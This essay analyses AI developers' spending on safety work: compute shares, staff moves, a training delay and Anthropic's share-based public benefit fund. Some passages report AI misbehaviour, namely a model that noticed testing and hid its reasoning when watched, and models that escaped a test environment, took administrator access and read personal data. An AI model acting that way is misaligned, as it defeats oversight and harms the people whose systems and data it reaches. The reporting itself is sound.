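Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, as Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of the year, then the 6% for safety work came to roughly $390 million in the quarter, or $1.6 billion a year. That is 2.3% of Anthropic's revenue. The true figure could be higher, because two-thirds was a minimum, or lower, if Anthropic defines research computing more narrowly than Tom's Hardware does.

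If new money were divided in the same proportions, each extra $1 billion spent on computing would put about $40 million into safety research, $630 million into capability research (work that makes models more powerful) and $330 million into serving customers. If Anthropic spent the roughly $79 billion it received in its main share offering this way, safety research would get about $3.2 billion. The financing would pay for some safety work, but capability research would get nearly 16 times as much.

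OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published comparable figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that every developer regularly publish accounts of its computing and that an independent auditor check them. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, but until they do, the 6% is the company's own count. It also covers only a single week. Safety teams may use far more computing just before a launch than in an ordinary week, so a yearly average would be more useful.

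### How each measure misleads

The share of computing that a developer reports as safety research depends on how it classifies work that also improves capability. Suppose Tern uses 100 chips for research, with 6 on safety, 84 on capability and 10 on work that serves both, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. Tern could report 6%, 11% or 16%, depending on whether it counts the shared work as capability, splits it evenly or counts it all as safety. Anthropic used the strictest method, counting computing that advanced both aims equally as capability work.

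*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define capability work in a way that would still hold if companies relabelled their projects. The definition errs towards counting harmless projects as capability work, to avoid missing ones that speed up AI. A regulator who adopted this approach would get low figures for safety spending from everyone, but could compare developers more fairly.

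Safeguard classifiers, which screen for misuse of a model, are another borderline case. In Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure, classifiers use 4% of a developer's computing and research outside capabilities uses another 4%, so including the classifiers would double the safety share. But classifiers need more computing whenever customers send more requests. When Larsen and Dean raise the customers' share of computing from 19% to 51%, the classifiers' share rises to 11%, although the developer screens each request no more carefully.

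A promise to give safety a fixed share also needs a clear base. If Tern pledges 20% of the computing it has bought so far and its total then quadruples, it can keep the promise with 5% of the new total.

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people are about 2% of its workforce. The effect could be larger than that share suggests, because some are senior team leaders and each transfer also takes someone off other work. It could be smaller if many of them mainly protect company secrets.

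Headcount is also a weaker measure of research effort than it used to be. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, nearly six for each employee. The agents also create safety work. Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Spending ten minutes on each blocked decision would take about 22 full-time staff. A low rate of blocks could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss problems.

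Safety spending figures leave out the sales that a developer gives up. In a reply that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed choices from the past year that he considers commercially costly. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise their looser rules to those customers. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China.

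Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic whose own list included Anthropic's heavy use of computing to speed up AI research, its deals for $500 billion of computing and the end of its commitment to pause. Amodei called the computing decisions ordinary business. thezvi agreed that Anthropic's choices had been costly, but thought other considerations had forced several of them. Neither list includes dollar amounts for what Anthropic gave up, so nobody can compare the two.

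The quality of testing before a release matters as much as its length. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it that someone was reading. Despite the extra time, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

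### When a smaller share buys more work

A developer's safety share can fall while its safety work grows. The table shows Tern's research computing over three years, with the initial assumption that every safety experiment costs $1 million.

| Year | Research computing | Safety share | Safety computing | Experiments at $1m each | Experiments at 1% of research computing each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
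| 1 | $100m | 20% | $20m | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | $400m | 10% | $40m | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | $1,500m | 6% | $90m | 90 | 6 |

Tern's safety team has 4.5 times as much computing in the third year as in the first. If its experiments still cost $1 million each, it can run 90 of them, and a headline about the collapse of its safety share would mislead. If each experiment has to run on Tern's newest model, and its cost rises in proportion to the research budget, the team can run only six, fewer than in the first year despite the extra $70 million. The share is then the better guide to how much safety work the team can do.

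Researchers can test many safety ideas on small models at low cost, and Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing than large training runs. A low share of spending on safety therefore doesn't prove neglect. But someone also has to examine each large new model before its release, and that safety work grows with the number and size of the models.

Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters. If its research computing grew at the same rate, the safety share could have fallen from 6% to 3.4% without any cut in safety spending. Interpreting next year's percentage therefore requires the total as well.

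The reverse can happen in a downturn. If Tern ran short of money in its fourth year and cut research computing to $600 million, it could raise the safety share to 10% and still spend a third less on safety than before. Managers could present the higher share as a stronger commitment to safety.

### Taking the computing from customers or from research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any new capability may be delayed to free computing for safety research.

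Taking computing for safety work from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new capability, but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer exposed to the danger at each level of capability. If customers will gain a great deal once the rapid development ends, delay does them more harm, so their computing is the better source. If they will gain less, it makes sense to use computing from capability research too.

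In Gan's main scenario, developers do extra safety work with computing that would otherwise serve customers, and they do most of it early. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if development at full speed is assumed to be less dangerous. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers these figures by at most one more percentage point. The results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which are very hard to check, so the comparison between taking computing from customers and taking it from capability research is more useful than the percentages.

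Gan's model has a regulator but no shareholders, and shareholders could change a manager's choice. Suppose Anthropic doubled safety research from about 4% of all its computing to 8%. Taking the extra computing from customers would cut the computing that serves them by about 12%. If sales fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose roughly $2 billion in sales a quarter, about five times what the chips cost. Taking it from capability research would cut that research by about 6% without reducing sales that quarter.

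A manager with an earnings report due would probably take computing for safety work from research, even where Gan's model implies that taking it from customers is better. A private developer about to raise money based on its next AI model might take it from customers instead. The type of financing could therefore affect where safety computing comes from as well as how much there is.

Larsen and Dean would take computing from capability research and shift much of it to customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but they think this would most likely not be enough on its own. Their plan would soften the immediate loss to investors, because a developer could sell more of its computing while its research slowed.

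### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic's prospectus said the company had postponed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Headlines in October described this more broadly as a pause in training. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its intellectual property and of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. On 30 November, Amodei gave better alignment as a second reason. WPXI reported that no security incident had prompted the delay.

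Protecting the weights helps safety, because a thief could use a stolen model without its maker's safeguards. But the weights are also one of the most valuable things that shareholders own, so the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice profit than a delay purely to study a model's behaviour would be.

An earlier stop came after an error left a cybersecurity testing environment connected to the internet. Four Anthropic models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, and one found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By early September it had resumed most of the work paused after such incidents, with new safeguards, according to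 Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In a count of computing used for safety, the suspended evaluations would have appeared as less safety work, although Anthropic stopped them out of caution.

Anthropic has not said what the delay to pre-training will cost. The earlier estimate for a six-week delay was about $10 billion of revenue, spread over a year. Several facts make the real loss uncertain:

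- Anthropic can use the chips for something else. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. If pre-training would have taken a tenth of Anthropic's computing for six weeks, the idle chips would cost about $450 million. Customers might pay more than $2 billion to use them, if the chips suited that work.
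- Existing products kept earning. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the delay. It has, however, held back the general release of some newer models, which could cost sales sooner than the training delay does.
- Progress is faster than it was. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of delay costs as much progress as 12 weeks would have cost then. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, as Tech Trenches noted.
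- The staff who moved were also expensive. Anthropic had about $6.6 million of yearly revenue for each employee, by thezvi's count, so 100 people correspond to $660 million a year. Most of any loss would come later, because many of them had been working on future models.

Published accounts do not show whether Anthropic's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust voted on the delay. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February Anthropic dropped its automatic commitment to pause, so someone now has to decide to stop.

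According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the current policy requires the board and the trust to approve Anthropic's risk report when the company decides to go ahead partly because of a marginal risk assessment. Such an assessment estimates how much danger a model adds to what other developers' models already create. This rule gives the trustees no equivalent say over how long a delay lasts.

Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez. An outside funder could ask both companies to name in advance who can extend a pause, who can end one and what evidence they would need.

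### Whether the source of funding explains the differences

Published risk reports don't show laboratories funded by a parent company doing more safety work than those that raise their own money, as one might expect if investor pressure reduced such work. In a review of Amodei's November essay, thezvi praised the reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, which raise their own money, but praised Google's only "on some occasions". He also doubted that any required report could stop xAI or Meta, or even the other three, from meeting the letter of the rules while ignoring their purpose.

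This rating is one reader's opinion of how candid the companies are, and a company can report candidly on a dangerous model. Even a careful rating would be weak evidence about the effect of funding, because there are only five companies and they differ in much more than funding. Anthropic's founders built it around safety, Google has had decades to develop its internal controls, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Moving one company from one group to the other could reverse the comparison.

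A change within one company would be better evidence. xAI raised its own money before it became part of SpaceX, so comparing its safety staff, computing and testing time before and after could show whether a parent's money made a difference. Similarly, if Anthropic publishes its July measurement again after its listing, using the same definitions, readers can compare the share before and after. Both comparisons would need care, since the models and the competition changed at the same time.

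### Giving the shares away

Developers' shares can also fund safety work outside the companies. On 18 October, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. With the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations, this would give about 20% of the company to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported that about half of the employees take part in the matching programme.

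The fund's 846.8 million shares imply a total of about 16.9 billion, which gives a rough idea of the sums at the 4 December price of $126:

| Source | Part of Anthropic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges of 80% | about 8% | about $167bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | about $107bn |
| Employees' pledges and matching | about 7% | about $153bn |
| Total | about 20% | about $427bn |

The employees' figure is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting the other two. The values would also fall if the holders tried to sell quickly.

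If 1% of this wealth went to safety in a year, that would be about $4.3 billion, more than two and a half times the value of the computing that Anthropic seems to give its own safety teams. But Anthropic has not promised a specific amount to AI safety. Its examples of uses for the fund include donations to nonprofits, direct payments to specific groups of people and help for workers affected by AI.

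The pledges differ in how binding they are. The Straits Times describes the founders' promise as 80% of their equity, and Hürriyet Daily News as 80% of their wealth. A pledge of wealth would cover the roughly $280 million that each founder received at the listing, but a pledge of equity might not. That sum is less than 1% of each founder's stake, so the difference is small today. It will matter more after May 2027, when the founders may sell another 29% of their shares.

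The fund could also grow with Anthropic's value. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed, Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Suppose Tern sets up a similar fund when it is worth $10 billion, with 5% of its shares, worth $500 million. If Tern's value rises by half to $15 billion and the board adds 2%, the fund holds 7%, worth $1.05 billion, more than double its original value. Prospective grantees would then gain proportionately more from Tern's growth than ordinary shareholders would.

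### Whether recipients can stay independent

Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the money, as it would not if it had given the money to an outside charity. Anthropic has promised to explain later who will govern the fund. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which removes one way to misuse the money. Elon Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public, which would leave no grant recipients for Anthropic to influence.

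Outside charities face a different problem. Suppose a charity that tests AI models spends $10 million a year, and Tern's employees want to support it. The form of the gift affects how freely the charity can criticise Tern:

| Gift | If the charity angers its donors | If Tern's share price halves |
|---|---|---|
| $50m in cash | It keeps the money | No effect |
| $50m in shares that it sells at once | It keeps the money | No effect |
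| $50m in shares that it must hold | It keeps the shares | It loses $25m, or two and a half years of work |
| $10m a year, renewed each year | It could lose next year's whole budget | Donors may have less to give |

The charity has little reason to fear that one critical report would halve Tern's share price. The yearly grant threatens its independence more, because a few disappointed donors could close the charity without giving a reason. A charity that takes $50 million in cash can publish the same report and still pay its staff for five years.

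If Anthropic's share price collapsed, the company would be under pressure to cut its safety teams just as the charities that might replace their work lost money on their Anthropic shares. The OpenAI Foundation faces a similar risk because its wealth is largely OpenAI shares. Charities can reduce this risk by selling early, but they would then miss any later gains, as Anthropic's employees did when they sold in April.

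Evaluators depend on access as well as money. METR examined Anthropic's work from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's permission to see internal data, and may soften its criticism to be invited back. A law guaranteeing access would protect it from this pressure, but a larger grant would not.

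Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". A yearly table of safety staff, computing and grants, with consistent definitions and an outside auditor's signature, would let readers check part of that progress.
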